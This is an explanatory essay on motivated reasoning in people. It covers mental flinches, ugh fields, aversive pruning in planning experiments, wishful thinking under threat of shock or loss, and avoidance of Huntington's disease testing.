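# Emotional Reactions as Clues to Motivated Reasoning

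## What a mental flinch is and how it relates to motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which a person's wishes, as well as the evidence, shape the conclusion. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly by comparing the judgments of people who want different answers. To catch it in their own thinking, a person needs a sign they can notice as they think. One possible sign is a brief feeling of anxiety, irritation or aversion as their thinking approaches an unwelcome conclusion. People who use this sign treat it as a reason to look at the question again, not as a hint about the answer.

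Suppose a researcher published a study last year reporting that a tutoring programme raised children's reading scores. Over lunch, a colleague who has been reusing her data tells her that the result may rest on a coding error, because her script seems to count some children twice. She feels a jolt. "I checked that," she says, and asks him how his grant application is going. She had read the script through once before submitting the paper, but she wasn't looking for children counted twice.

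The jolt is a feeling, and the *flinch* that follows is a quick, often barely conscious turning away from a thought because it feels unpleasant. Hers takes about a second, and by the time she asks about the grant she has already stopped picturing the script. *Defensiveness* is the urge to resist or counterattack when a belief, a choice or one's self-image seems threatened. Her "I checked that" is a little defensive, and she would be more so if she went on to remind her colleague of his own mistakes. Either reaction can occur without the other. Someone alone at night can flinch with nobody to resist, and someone defensive can argue about the script for an hour without turning away from the thought.

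The researcher's *attachment* to her belief was there before lunch, meaning that the belief was worth something to her apart from whether it was true. The economists Bénabou and Tirole describe such beliefs as the outcome of a usually implicit trade-off between accuracy and desirability, and they expect people to defend them against many kinds of evidence. It is less settled what makes a belief valuable in this way. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review of the field, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) consider the best single predictor to be how central the belief is to a person's identity. On that view, a coffee drinker who resists bad news about coffee is protecting part of how they see themselves as well as the pleasure of drinking it. The review leaves open whether every case fits, because similar biases appear in abstract learning tasks where nobody's identity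 is at stake. The researcher's case fits easily because she thinks of herself as careful. She may be treating "is there an error?" and "am I careless?" as one question, which teachers of these methods call a bucket error.

That evening she thinks of reasons why the result must be sound. Two referees passed the paper, another group found a similar effect, and the colleague isn't much of a programmer. All of this may be true, but it is still *rationalization*, which means giving reasons for a conclusion that something else has already settled. She had dismissed the colleague's point before any of these reasons occurred to her. Six months later, she may no longer feel a jolt. If by then she has neither opened the script nor noticed that she hasn't, she has a *blind spot*, a question that a person keeps failing to examine without noticing the failure.

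None of this bears on whether the script really counts children twice. It may not.

### Two goals in reasoning

Researchers still start from a distinction that the psychologist Ziva Kunda drew in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). People sometimes reason with the goal of being accurate, whatever the answer, and sometimes with a directional goal, which is to reach a particular conclusion. By motivation Kunda meant any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning, even a minor or unselfish one. In her account, both kinds of goal affect which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person uses. Someone with an accuracy goal picks the ones that seem most appropriate, while someone with a directional goal picks the ones that seem most likely to produce the desired answer.

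A person can have both goals at once, as the researcher at lunch surely does. Some writers therefore say that all reasoning is motivated. But as Hutmacher and colleagues note, "motivated reasoning" usually refers only to cases where a strong directional goal outweighs the goal of accuracy and shifts the conclusion.

Wanting to be accurate does help. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions and less on ethnic stereotypes when they graded essays. But being told of the need for justification only after they had seen the information made no difference to people's judgments, which matters for anyone who hopes to fix their thinking after the fact. In one study, people who expected to justify themselves reasoned in a more complex way but did worse, because they gave weight to irrelevant facts. Trying harder only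 helps people who have a better method available and know that it is better.

Kunda argues that directional reasoning has limits. People cannot simply decide to believe what they like. They draw the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. This is why the researcher says "I checked that", which an outsider might accept as a reason, and not "I would hate for there to be an error." She doesn't see that she has searched her memory selectively, recalling that she read the script but not what she was reading it for. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for people's failure to realise that with a different wish they would have retrieved different facts, and might have justified the opposite conclusion just as comfortably. *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning* (Epley and Gilovich, 2016) likewise argues that people reason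 their way to the beliefs they want rather than simply adopting them.

Some of the evidence for this selective search is fairly direct. Kunda and two colleagues led some students to think that introversion was desirable and others to think the same of extraversion, then asked them to recall their own past behaviour. Students led to favour introversion recalled introverted memories first and recalled more of them. In a companion study, students led to favour introversion also recalled such memories faster. But the effect was limited, as extraverts still described themselves as considerably more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait they had been led to favour.

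Kunda interprets an older experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith in the same way. They induced people to describe a boring task as very enjoyable, interesting and exciting. Those people afterwards rated the task at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, against a baseline of about −0.45. They had come to view the task mildly favorably, but much less favorably than they had described it. Kunda takes such limits as indirect evidence that people consult their real memories and attitudes, but only a convenient part of them.

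If she is right, motivated reasoning feels much like ordinary reasoning. The researcher could inspect her three reasons that evening and find nothing wrong with any of them, because the bias lies in what she didn't retrieve, and she can't inspect that. The jolt is of interest mainly because it came earlier and she did feel it.

A flinch also falls partly outside what Kunda set out to explain. She limited her review to how people form judgments and weigh evidence, and mostly left out studies of which information people choose to look at. Her theory covers the evening, when the researcher constructed a case, but at lunch the researcher only stopped thinking about the script, which takes very little justification.

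### Where the practice comes from

Hutmacher and colleagues open with a passage from Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1620 that once people have settled on an opinion, they fail to notice the examples against it, disregard them, or draw fine distinctions to explain them away. Charles Darwin had a routine for dealing with part of this problem.

Darwin describes a "golden rule" in *My Several Publications*, a chapter of his autobiography, *Recollections of the development of my mind & character* (written 1876–1882). For many years, whenever he came across a published fact, a new observation or a thought that went against his general results, he noted it "without fail and at once", because he had found that he forgot such things far more readily than favourable ones. Because of this habit, he says, critics of *On the Origin of Species* raised very few objections that he had not at least noticed and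 tried to answer.

Darwin's rule applied to facts that opposed his results. He doesn't mention a feeling, and he could follow the rule without any skill at watching his own reactions, which makes it easier to use than most later methods. But a rule about writing down objections only works on objections a person has already met, and the same chapter contains an example of this gap. When he sketched his theory in 1844, he overlooked what he calls a problem of great importance, namely why the descendants of one stock grow more and more different from one another as they change. Years later he was astonished that he could have missed it, though nothing suggests that he was avoiding the question.

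Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, shifted attention to the feeling itself. In *Singlethink*, an essay of 6 October 2007, he recalls being fifteen and enjoying a flattering memory. At about six or seven, he had refused to join a summer-camp game in which the boys took turns hitting and being hit, and a counsellor had sent him to sit in the corner. He had come to treat the refusal as proof that even as a small child he would take no pleasure in hurting others. Then he realized that he had actually refused because he didn't want to get hurt, and preferred sitting in the corner to being hit.

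It struck him more that he had known the true version all along. Each time he came near it, he had glanced at it for a fraction of a second and looked away. Now that he knew what looking away felt like, he resolved to notice the feeling whenever it came back and to look at whatever he had been pushing aside. He called this skill of noticing that one is forgetting something, and then remembering it, "singlethink". The name comes from George Orwell's "doublethink", in which a person forgets something and then forgets having forgotten it.

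This is one man's recollection of an adolescent insight about an even earlier memory, so it is weak evidence. But it clearly describes a mental flinch, and one that happened when no one had challenged him, so he wasn't defending himself against anyone.

Two groups turned the idea into a teachable habit. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a blog and forum about reasoning, decisions and artificial intelligence, in 2009. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded in 2012, grew out of the LessWrong community. By its own count, CFAR ran about 60 workshops of four and a half days up to early 2020, and it resumed them in 2025.

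In November 2012 Salamon posted a *Checklist of rationality habits* on LessWrong, based on the workshops. The version on CFAR's site, the *Rationality Checklist*, is for personal use and gives no score. Readers ask themselves when they last used each habit, from "never" to "today / yesterday". One habit is to notice one's mind flinching away from a thought and then to "flag that area as requiring more deliberate exploration". In Salamon's own example, when she felt socially uncomfortable she would try to make other people feel mistaken so that she would feel less vulnerable. She needed several attempts to put this into words because she kept wanting to drop the subject.

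Nearby items on the list concern what the researcher did next. One is to notice when you are arguing for a side instead of working out which side to choose. Another is to look for the actual causes of a belief and set aside justifications that played no part in it. Salamon also admits there that her first thoughts are usually defensive when someone criticises her. The flinch is one of several warning signs and tends to come early.

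### What has to be true for this to work

The practice depends on three claims: that feelings steer reasoning, that people can notice those feelings, and that noticing them helps. A person could accept the first claim and doubt the other two.

Kunda had some unusually good evidence that feelings influence reasoning. In the 1970s critics had argued that people who seem to be thinking wishfully might simply find flattering conclusions more plausible, given what they already believe. (The researcher could say this too, if her scripts have nearly always been right.) The evidence against this explanation came from experiments in which people freely agreed to say something they did not believe and then shifted their attitudes toward what they had said. The shift disappeared when the experimenters gave them a tranquilizer, and it shrank when the experimenters led them to blame their agitation on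 something else, such as a pill. Differences in prior beliefs can't easily explain either result.

Kunda suggested that bodily arousal works as "a red light", from which people infer that a particular thought worries them. They then look for reasons to reject that thought. She did not think arousal was always necessary, since someone diagnosed with a deadly disease can know there is cause for concern without a racing heart. The one study she found that tested other cues to worry gave mixed results. The evidence that feelings play this role is therefore strong in one kind of experiment, but her broader version of the idea was a proposal.

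The pill result casts some doubt on the claim about noticing. If people can attribute their discomfort to a pill or an unpleasant room, they can feel it without knowing its cause. Kunda thought this confusion might be limited to such experiments, where people have no obvious reason to worry. That may be true, but the causes of everyday flinches are often just as unclear. Yudkowsky and Salamon both report success at noticing flinches, though Salamon says it was hard, and neither could know how many they missed.

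In a later post about a reader survey on the checklist, CFAR treats noticing as the step that must come before trying to reason more clearly, and calls the flinch a good sign that motivated reasoning may be about to start. It advises pausing at that moment, remembering that one would rather know the truth, and finding a line of retreat, which is a plan for living with the unwelcome answer if it is true. Two of the readers' stories suggest what noticing achieves by itself. One reader, while writing advice on time management, noticed an urge to avoid certain topics, which turned out to be the ones where the reader's own habits were weakest. Another admired the early opponents of slavery, wondered what the modern counterpart would be, thought of animal rights, and flinched because they were not an active vegetarian. That reader recorded a "very likely inconsistency" that deserved more thought.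 Neither reader reports having changed a belief or a habit yet.

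## How an unpleasant feeling turns thinking away from a subject

Kunda's evidence suggests that discomfort can influence what people conclude, but it doesn't explain how a feeling that lasts a second could keep someone away from a subject for six months. The usual explanation comes from research on how people and animals learn to avoid things.

When her colleague mentions the script, the tutoring researcher first expects something bad, perhaps a public correction, and feels uncomfortable. She turns her attention to his grant application, and the discomfort fades. The relief rewards her for changing the subject, so she is more likely to change it next time, and she does it sooner. A month later, seeing the project folder may be enough to make her check her email instead.

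The relief step is puzzling because nothing obviously rewarding follows a successful escape. Kim, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2006), in *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?*, scanned the brains of 16 people while they chose between two actions, sometimes to win money and sometimes to avoid losing it. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region that responds to rewards, rose both when people won and when they avoided a loss. This supports the idea that escape is rewarding in itself, although they escaped by choosing an action rather than by dropping a thought.

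### Ugh fields

Roko Mijic's LessWrong post "Ugh fields" (12 April 2010) describes the last step, in which avoidance comes sooner and sooner. An *ugh field* is a subject that repeated bad experiences have made unpleasant to think about, so a person's attention turns away from it.

Mijic gives the example of a person with a wandering mind who gets into trouble a few times for not answering official letters. At first only the trouble is unpleasant. Later the person feels bad when opening a letter, then when seeing one, and eventually when even thinking about bills. The person leaves the letters unopened until a late notice arrives with a $25 fine, which makes the person feel worse about the next letter.

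He suggested that the brain may be using something like *temporal difference learning*, a rule in which each moment takes on part of the value of the moment that follows it. This moves discomfort backwards. For example, suppose someone thinks of a letter, opens it and finds a fine that feels like −10. Suppose also that with each experience, what the person expects at each moment moves halfway towards what came next.

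| | Feeling on opening the letter | Feeling on thinking of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the first fine | −5 | 0 |
| After the second | −7.5 | −2.5 |
| After the third | −8.75 | −5 |

After one fine, thinking about letters is still painless. After three, it hurts as much as opening one did after the first.

Late fines should teach people to open their letters, and the fact that they often don't is a fair objection to the theory. This is probably because relief follows the avoidance within a second or so, while the fine comes weeks later and people associate it with the letters rather than with avoiding them. Someone who leaves letters unopened also never finds out that most of them are harmless. Even good experiences may change the feeling slowly. One reader of Mijic's post used a press-release service that had once been miserable to deal with. He still flinched each time he prepared a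 release, even though the company had since made the service quick and pleasant and he had already sent several releases through the new system.

Ugh fields can also spread. Another reader described avoiding the inbox because of a single email. After a few days, the reader was also avoiding it because it probably held other messages that were overdue for a reply. This second fear was accurate, since avoiding the inbox had left those messages unanswered.

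This kind of learning would leave a blind spot without any memory of a decision to avoid the subject. If the researcher had told herself "I'll check the script after the deadline", she could remember that later and feel guilty about it. But when the discomfort arrives at the sight of the folder, she turns away before she has asked herself anything about the script, so she has no decision to remember. She can avoid the folder without knowing what is in it, because she needs only to recognise it, just as Mijic's letter-avoider needs only to recognise an envelope.

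All of this is a hypothesis. Mijic relied on everyday experience, and although many readers recognised themselves in his description, that doesn't show he had the cause right. Salamon has come to think that a flinch usually protects something the person cares about, which would make it less of a conditioned reflex than Mijic supposed.

### Looking and seeing

People who learned to avoid every painful thought would soon be unable to recognise danger. Psychiatrist Scott Alexander starts from this problem in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. A person mauled by lions should become less inclined to visit places with lions. This is *reinforcement learning*, in which actions that turn out worse than expected become less likely. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant. If the visual system learned in the same way, it would learn not to see lions,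 and the person would be eaten.

Alexander therefore divides the brain roughly into parts that choose behaviour, which learn from pleasure and pain, and parts that work out what is true, which mostly don't. Some acts involve both. If there is a yellowish blob at the edge of your vision, you have to turn your head to find out whether it is a lion. Turning your head is also a behaviour, so a bad result can punish it. He thinks most people would turn their heads, but would be less likely to check a budgeting program that might show they are behind on their taxes.

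On this account, people can train themselves not to check whether their taxes are done, but they can't easily train themselves to believe the taxes are done, because a letter from the tax office would convince them otherwise. Much of ordinary reasoning consists of small acts like checking, choosing which source to read, or deciding how long to dwell on an awkward fact. Alexander suggests that reward and punishment may partly affect even how much weight people give a contrary fact.

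He labels the part about brain architecture as speculation and asks readers to tell him of any research on which brain regions learn this way. The account fits Kunda's view that people can't believe whatever they like but can search selectively. It also implies that an expected loss can cut short a purely mental act, such as thinking one more step ahead, and this can be tested.

### Stopping at a large loss

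Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, tested almost exactly that. Their 46 volunteers saw six boxes on a screen and moved between them with two keys. From each box, the two keys led to two different boxes, and every move won or lost a fixed sum. The ordinary sums were gains of 140 and 20 pence and a loss of 20 pence. One large loss was 140 pence for one group, 100 for another and 70 for a third.

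Volunteers first practised until they could reach a target box in a set number of moves in nine attempts out of ten. They then played 48 rounds, of which the researchers analysed the last 24. Each round began in a random box, and the volunteer had to make two to eight moves and earn as much as possible in total. On half of the rounds, volunteers had to work out the last two to four moves in their heads, because they entered them together without seeing any results in between.

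A *decision tree* lays out the possible sequences as branches. Eight moves with two options each give 256 sequences, far too many to consider one by one, so people have to *prune*, or leave some branches unexamined. *Aversive pruning* means dropping a line of thought as soon as it reaches a large loss, without looking at what lies beyond. Here are two of the eight branches in a three-move round for the group whose large loss was 70 pence:

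```
Start (box 3)
 |
 |-- -20 --> box 4 -- +20 --> box 2 --  -20 --> box 3    total -20
 |
 |-- -70 --> box 6 -- -20 --> box 1 -- +140 --> box 2    total +50
      ^
      a person who prunes stops here and never counts the +140
```

In this round, someone who refuses the large loss gives up 70 pence. With a large loss of 100, the lower branch totals +20 and refusing it costs 40 pence. With a large loss of 140, both branches total −20 and refusing costs nothing. Huys and colleagues chose the sums so that pruning would cost one group nothing and the other two groups progressively more. If people pruned only when it didn't lose them money, the groups should have differed in how much they pruned.

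They found no such difference. A model with a separate pruning rate for each group explained the choices no better than a model with one rate for everyone, and pruning cost the 70-pence group the most money. The researchers call the habit Pavlovian, meaning that a cue triggers it automatically whether or not it helps. Pigeons, for example, keep pecking a light that has come to predict food even when pecking makes them lose the food. But each group had only about 15 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

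To separate pruning from other mistakes, the researchers fitted a series of mathematical models to the choices. The simplest assumed full look-ahead, in which a person adds up every sequence to its end. It favoured the move the person actually made 77% of the time. The best model did so 91% of the time. It gave each person one probability of breaking off the calculation after a large loss and another of breaking off after any other move. In the tree above, if *S* is the chance of carrying on after a large loss and *G* the chance of carrying on otherwise, the lower branch feels worth

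−70 + *S* × (−20 + *G* × 140).

Suppose, for illustration, that *G* is 0.9 for some person. The upper branch then feels worth about −18. If the person doesn't treat large losses differently, *S* is also 0.9, and the lower branch feels worth about +25. If *S* falls to 0.6, the lower branch feels worth about −6, which is still better than −18, but by much less. Once *S* drops below about one half, the person prefers the upper branch and loses 70 pence.

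The model's estimated chance of stopping was higher after large losses than after other moves for 40 of the 46 people. But pruning explains only part of the improvement from 77% to 91%, because the best model also included a learned preference for boxes that had paid well before. With one move left in box 6, for example, people could gain 20 pence by moving to box 3. On about 40% of these occasions they moved to box 1 instead and lost 20 pence, apparently because box 1 usually led to the big prize.

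People also didn't prune every time. In the three-move round above, the 70-pence group took the branch through the loss, but they tended to miss it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move round. Huys and colleagues show that a fixed rate of pruning can produce this pattern with these particular sums. The pattern also fits the common-sense idea that people take shortcuts when there is a lot to work out.

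Huys and colleagues still found pruning after allowing for people's dislike of losing money, which could have made some sequences look just as bad. Suppose a sequence loses 20, loses 100 and then wins 140. If people stop at the large loss, they never count the 140. To find the sequence equally bad after looking to the end, they would have to feel the loss of 100 as a loss of 240. The researchers estimated that people felt the largest loss about 1.4 times as strongly as an equal gain.

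### Later studies of pruning

In *The Neural Basis of Aversive Pavlovian Guidance during Planning* (2017), Lally and colleagues had people do an adapted version of the task in a brain scanner. The subgenual cingulate cortex was active when pruning influenced people's plans, in a pattern distinct from those for planning in general and for weighing outcomes. People who pruned more also had a different response in the insula, another brain region, when they actually received a large loss. In *Bonsai trees in your brain*, a talk on this work, Roiser reported that every participant planned worse when the best sequence included a large loss.

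The pruning itself has replicated well. *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* (Faulkner, Huys and colleagues, 2022) found it again in 30 depressed and 31 healthy people. The study used only the 140-pence loss, so it doesn't show that people prune when it costs them money. *Computational Mechanisms Underlying Multi-Step Planning Deficits in Methamphetamine Use Disorder* (Lavalley, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) used a loss of 70 points, at which pruning reduces the points people can win. It tested 40 people with methamphetamine use disorder and 49 healthy people, and a model with pruning again fitted the choices best. Those who pruned more won fewer points, and the group with the disorder pruned more than the healthy group. Huys co-wrote both papers, so the replications aren't fully independent.

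The evidence for a link with mood is much weaker. In the 2012 study, people with more symptoms of depression pruned more after large losses. The participants were all healthy volunteers with low depression scores, averaging 3.7 on a standard questionnaire, and the researchers didn't find the link they had also predicted with neuroticism, a general tendency toward negative emotion. The same group didn't find the link with depression again in a 2015 study. Faulkner and colleagues found no difference in pruning between depressed and healthy people, and among the depressed, they found no relation between pruning and either depression or anxiety. Lally and colleagues reported a relation with mild anxiety, but Lavalley and colleagues found none with their measures of lasting anxiety. For now there is little reason to think that gloomy or anxious people prune more.

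### From money to beliefs

The pruning seen in the laboratory resembles the flinch in that a person stops thinking at a bad point and loses something by stopping. But the two differ in several ways, some of them important.

The volunteers could avoid losing 70 pence by not choosing the branch, and pruning a plan in this way is often sensible. But ignoring a fact doesn't change it, so if the researcher's script counts children twice, leaving it closed won't fix the error.

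The volunteers also saw the bad news, because a double minus sign appeared under a box when a large loss was possible from there. They failed to consider what came after the loss. The closest parallel in the researcher's case would be to think "there may be an error" and stop there, without considering that she could publish a correction or that the programme might still work. This may be a common way of getting stuck, but it is different from never opening the folder.

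Nobody asked the volunteers what they felt or whether they knew they had skipped anything, so the experiments can't show that discomfort caused the pruning, or that pruning leaves a blind spot. Lavalley and colleagues came closest to testing the role of feeling, by having people breathe through a mask that resisted each breath. This raised anxiety but didn't increase pruning overall, and the people with methamphetamine use disorder pruned less with the resistance than without it. *Experimentally induced and real-world anxiety have no demonstrable effect on goal-directed behaviour* reports a similar result from another kind of planning task. General anxiety doesn't seem to make people drop lines of thought, but discomfort about the particular thing they are considering might still do so. Experimenters have used electric shocks to study threats more frightening than a loss of pence.

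People sometimes ignore a possibility because it is unlikely, even if it isn't unpleasant. In *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, people steered a spaceship between planets to collect points, and they ignored unlikely branches of the decision tree. When someone fails to think about a possibility, they may just be saving effort.

Threats also sometimes hold attention instead of repelling it. The review *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* describes a task in which people learned which actions led to a reward token and which to a punishment token. On some rounds, the experimenters told participants that the punishment token had no effect, which was true. Participants still had trouble ignoring it, and those who worried more in daily life had more trouble. A person who lies awake going over a possible mistake is not avoiding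 the subject, but they may be no closer to an answer.

After the task, Lavalley and colleagues tested how well people remembered the moves and their values. The group that pruned more remembered less, particularly about moves with large losses. The researchers point out that people who avoid those moves see them less often, which alone would weaken their memory of them. Avoidance may create blind spots by leaving people knowing less about the things they avoid, whatever they felt at the time.

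### A stricter standard for bad news

People often examine an unwelcome thought more closely than a welcome one instead of dropping it. The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed this in 1992 with a fake medical test. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert described their experiments in a newspaper article that appears in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*.

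Ditto and Lopez told people they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip and watched to see whether it turned green. They told some people that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so everyone saw the same thing. People who believed an unchanged strip meant they had the deficiency waited much longer before accepting the result, were more likely to test themselves again, and rated the test as less accurate.

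In another experiment, people judged a student's intelligence from damning information on cards, which they turned over one at a time until they reached a firm conclusion. People who liked the student kept turning cards over, apparently hoping for something better, while people who disliked the student stopped after a few.

According to Thomas Gilovich, people ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" about one they dislike. The first question is easy to answer with a yes because almost any claim has some support, and the second is easy to answer with a no because almost any evidence has a weakness. Taber and Lodge (2006) found the same pattern in politics in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*. They gave people arguments on both sides of gun control and affirmative action, and the participants argued against those they disagreed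 with while accepting the others uncritically.

The saliva experiment is harder to interpret than it looks because extra scrutiny can be reasonable. A young person who feels well has grounds to doubt a test result that indicates illness, and wrongly accepting a serious diagnosis could be harmful, so waiting longer is not necessarily irrational. Extra scrutiny is harder to justify in the card experiment, because liking a student is no reason to expect better grades from them. In both experiments, though, people's hopes influenced when they stopped looking, which can distort a conclusion even if they judge each piece of evidence fairly.

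Suppose the researcher does open the script, the script does count some children twice, and each check has a 20% chance of missing the error. If she runs one check and accepts the result, she wrongly clears the script 20% of the time. Now suppose she accepts a clean result at once but checks again in a different way whenever she finds a problem, up to three checks in all. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one comes out clean is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Checking again only after a bad result therefore more than doubles her chance of reaching the wrong answer.

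## Experiments on fear, loss and avoided information

Ditto and Lopez's volunteers had some reason to doubt a bad result from the saliva test, because they felt well. To test whether dread alone changes what people believe, an experimenter has to make one of two equally likely answers frightening, vary which one it is, and leave people no way to prevent the outcome. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) reported five such experiments, with 1,714 people, in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*.

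### Judging a pattern that may bring a shock

In the first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam wore an electrode on one wrist and watched a screen. A striped patch appeared for 150 milliseconds, and they had to decide whether it tilted left or right. They knew beforehand which tilt meant a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds and which meant they were safe. Each person had rated the shock between 7 and 9 out of 10 for pain. Their answers had no effect on the shock, and correct answers could earn them money, so they did best by reporting what they saw.

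Three later online experiments replaced the shock with the loss of money participants had received at the start. One used the same striped patch. Another showed eight patches in a row and asked which way they leaned overall. The last showed 100 red and blue dots and gave people up to 40 seconds to decide which colour was more common.

Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking as accuracy on harmless patterns minus accuracy on threatening ones. Someone who always reported the harmless pattern would score 100, someone who always reported the threatening one would score −100, and someone whose hopes had no influence would score about zero. Each tilt or colour was threatening on some rounds and harmless on others, so a habit of answering "left" couldn't produce a difference in accuracy.

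| What people judged | What they feared | People | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One tilted patch | Electric shock | 60 | 4.1 |
| One tilted patch | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 221 | 16.6 |
| Eight tilted patches | Losing £1 | 426 | 4.3 |
| Red and blue dots | Losing £1 | 407 | 8.5 |

Averaged across all participants in these four experiments, accuracy was 78.1% for harmless patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the threat removed almost a third of participants' advantage over guessing. It is unclear why the gap varied so much. The shock may have had a small effect because people who sign up for an experiment with electric shocks mind them less than most people do.

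In all four experiments, the gap was larger when the pattern was harder to make out. In the shock experiment, it was about 2.5 points for the two easier levels of tilt and about 8 points for the hardest. This fits Kunda's view that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, since an unclear pattern leaves more room for a hopeful interpretation.

In the online experiments, 81% of those asked correctly said that their answer didn't control the outcome, and their gap was about as large as everyone else's (8.3 points against 9.7). A half-belief in such control therefore doesn't seem to explain why people reported the harmless pattern. Accuracy on rounds where no loss was possible fell between the scores on harmless and threatening patterns, and in the dot experiment it almost equalled the average of the two. If the threat had simply rattled people and made them careless,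 they should have done clearly better on those rounds. In the shock experiment, people also rated their confidence, under a payment rule that rewarded honesty, and their confidence shifted by about as much as their answers did, so they weren't just pressing the more pleasant button.

The tendency also differed from person to person. Most people leaned towards hope, but some leaned the other way. When the researchers split each person's rounds in half, the gaps in the two halves correlated at about 0.5.

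Everyone in these experiments had to look at the pattern and give an answer, so the results show people interpreting evidence optimistically, not avoiding it.

### Why paying for accuracy didn't help

Engelmann and colleagues took the trade-off between accuracy and comfort that Bénabou and Tirole describe and wrote it as a formula before testing it:

*W* = 2*σqZ* / (*M* + 2*λ*)

*W* is the amount of wishful thinking. On the top line, *Z* is how bad the shock or loss would be, *q* is its probability once the threatening pattern has appeared (one third here), and *σ* is how much the person suffers from anticipating it. Their product is the comfort a person gains by shifting their belief towards safety. The two terms on the bottom line limit that shift. *M* is the prize for accuracy, and *λ* is the mental effort of believing something other than what the evidence suggests, which is greater when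 the evidence is clear.

The formula gives how far a person would shift their belief if they weighed all this perfectly. A shift of size *d* brings comfort of *σqZ* × *d*, but the penalty grows with the square of *d*, so large shifts are penalized much more heavily than small ones. The best shift is *σqZ* / (*M* + 2*λ*). It lowers belief in the right answer when the pattern is threatening and raises it when the pattern is harmless, so the gap between the two cases is twice the size of the shift.

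If, in arbitrary units, *σqZ* is 1, *M* is 2 and *λ* is 4, the shift is 1/10. Someone whose honest confidence in the right answer is 70% then ends up at 60% if that answer is threatening and at 80% if it is harmless, a gap of 20 points. Raising the prize from 2 to 12 should halve the gap to 10 points. Doubling the harm instead should double the gap to 40 points.

The formula correctly predicted that people would show some wishful thinking, and that they would show less of it when the evidence was clearer. It also predicted that wishful thinking would decrease when accuracy paid more and increase when the loss was larger, but neither effect appeared.

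More strikingly, in the experiment that found the largest gap, raising the prize from £0.10 to £8 left wishful thinking almost unchanged, at 16.6 and 17.0 points respectively. Two other experiments raised the prize 200-fold, from £0.05 to £10, and found no overall reduction either. People had noticed the money, because they took longer over their answers and reported concentrating harder. With £8 at stake, they were right on 60.3% of threatening patterns, compared with 71.2% when no loss was possible. The bias therefore cost them an expected £0.87 or so, roughly ten minutes' pay on the platform where they had signed up.

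The test of larger losses is less decisive. Raising the loss from £0.10 to £5 increased the gap by only 2.7 points, which could be chance. But people's reported anxiety rose only from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, so the larger loss may not have been much more frightening.

Higher pay did help some people in the dot experiment, where effort could produce better evidence. When asked afterwards whether they had counted the dots, 9% said always, 38% sometimes and 53% never. Those who sometimes counted showed less wishful thinking when the prize was high. Those who always counted had little bias for the money to reduce. They took 14.4 seconds per round on average and were right 88% of the time, against 3.1 seconds and 73% for those who never counted. People decided for themselves whether to count, so the counters may have differed in other ways, and only 36 people always counted. The pattern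 still makes sense, because people can count dots that are still on the screen, but concentrating doesn't make their memory of a patch that vanished after 150 milliseconds any clearer.

Engelmann and colleagues therefore suggest a different model, in which wishful thinking carries no penalty up to a limit set by the clarity of the evidence, and is impossible beyond it. If they are right, the tutoring researcher from the earlier sections will gain little from reminding herself that accuracy matters as she recalls her script, and would do better to open it and count the children.

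### Losses and gains

The fifth experiment tested whether the prospect of a loss mattered, or whether any stake would have the same effect. One group of 300 people started with £16 and lost £0.50 each time the bad pattern appeared. Another 300 started with nothing and gained £0.50 each time the good pattern appeared. Over 32 rounds, both groups could expect to finish with £8, and only the description of the payoffs differed.

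The group facing losses showed wishful thinking of about 14 points. The group hoping for gains showed none, and was instead about 5 points more accurate on the disappointing pattern. They may have been hedging, since someone who correctly answers "no gain" has at least a chance of the accuracy bonus as consolation. Consistent with this, the reversal was small and statistically uncertain among people who described themselves as risk-seeking. Most earlier laboratory studies of wishful thinking had used gains, which may be why their results were so mixed.

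The evidence that a feared loss distorts judgment is stronger than the evidence that the feeling of anxiety causes the distortion. The group facing losses reported only slightly more anxiety, 3.32 against 2.88 on a five-point scale. In the earlier experiments, people who reported more anxiety also showed more wishful thinking, but the link was weak and became statistically significant only after the researchers excluded people who had found the instructions difficult. Nobody measured anxiety physically. Anger, for example in a political argument, may affect judgment differently.

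### Choosing not to find out

Outside the laboratory, people can often avoid the pattern altogether. *Information avoidance* means choosing not to learn something that is available and would be useful. A well-known case involves genetic testing for Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disease that usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50 and leads to death about 20 years later. A person with an affected parent has a 50% chance of having inherited it, and since 1993 a blood test costing a few hundred dollars has been able to show whether they did.

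In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013), Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey used records of 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk of Huntington's disease and hadn't taken the genetic test when they joined the study. Only about 7% took it over ten years. Those who didn't were often far too optimistic about their risk. At regular visits, an examiner looked for early signs such as involuntary movements. Untested people who the examiner was at least 99% sure had the disease estimated their own risk at 52% on average, and 11% of them said they had no chance of carrying the gene.

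They also planned their lives accordingly. People who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they didn't. Most untested people behaved like those who knew they didn't carry it, and only those with the most pronounced signs began to differ in retirement.

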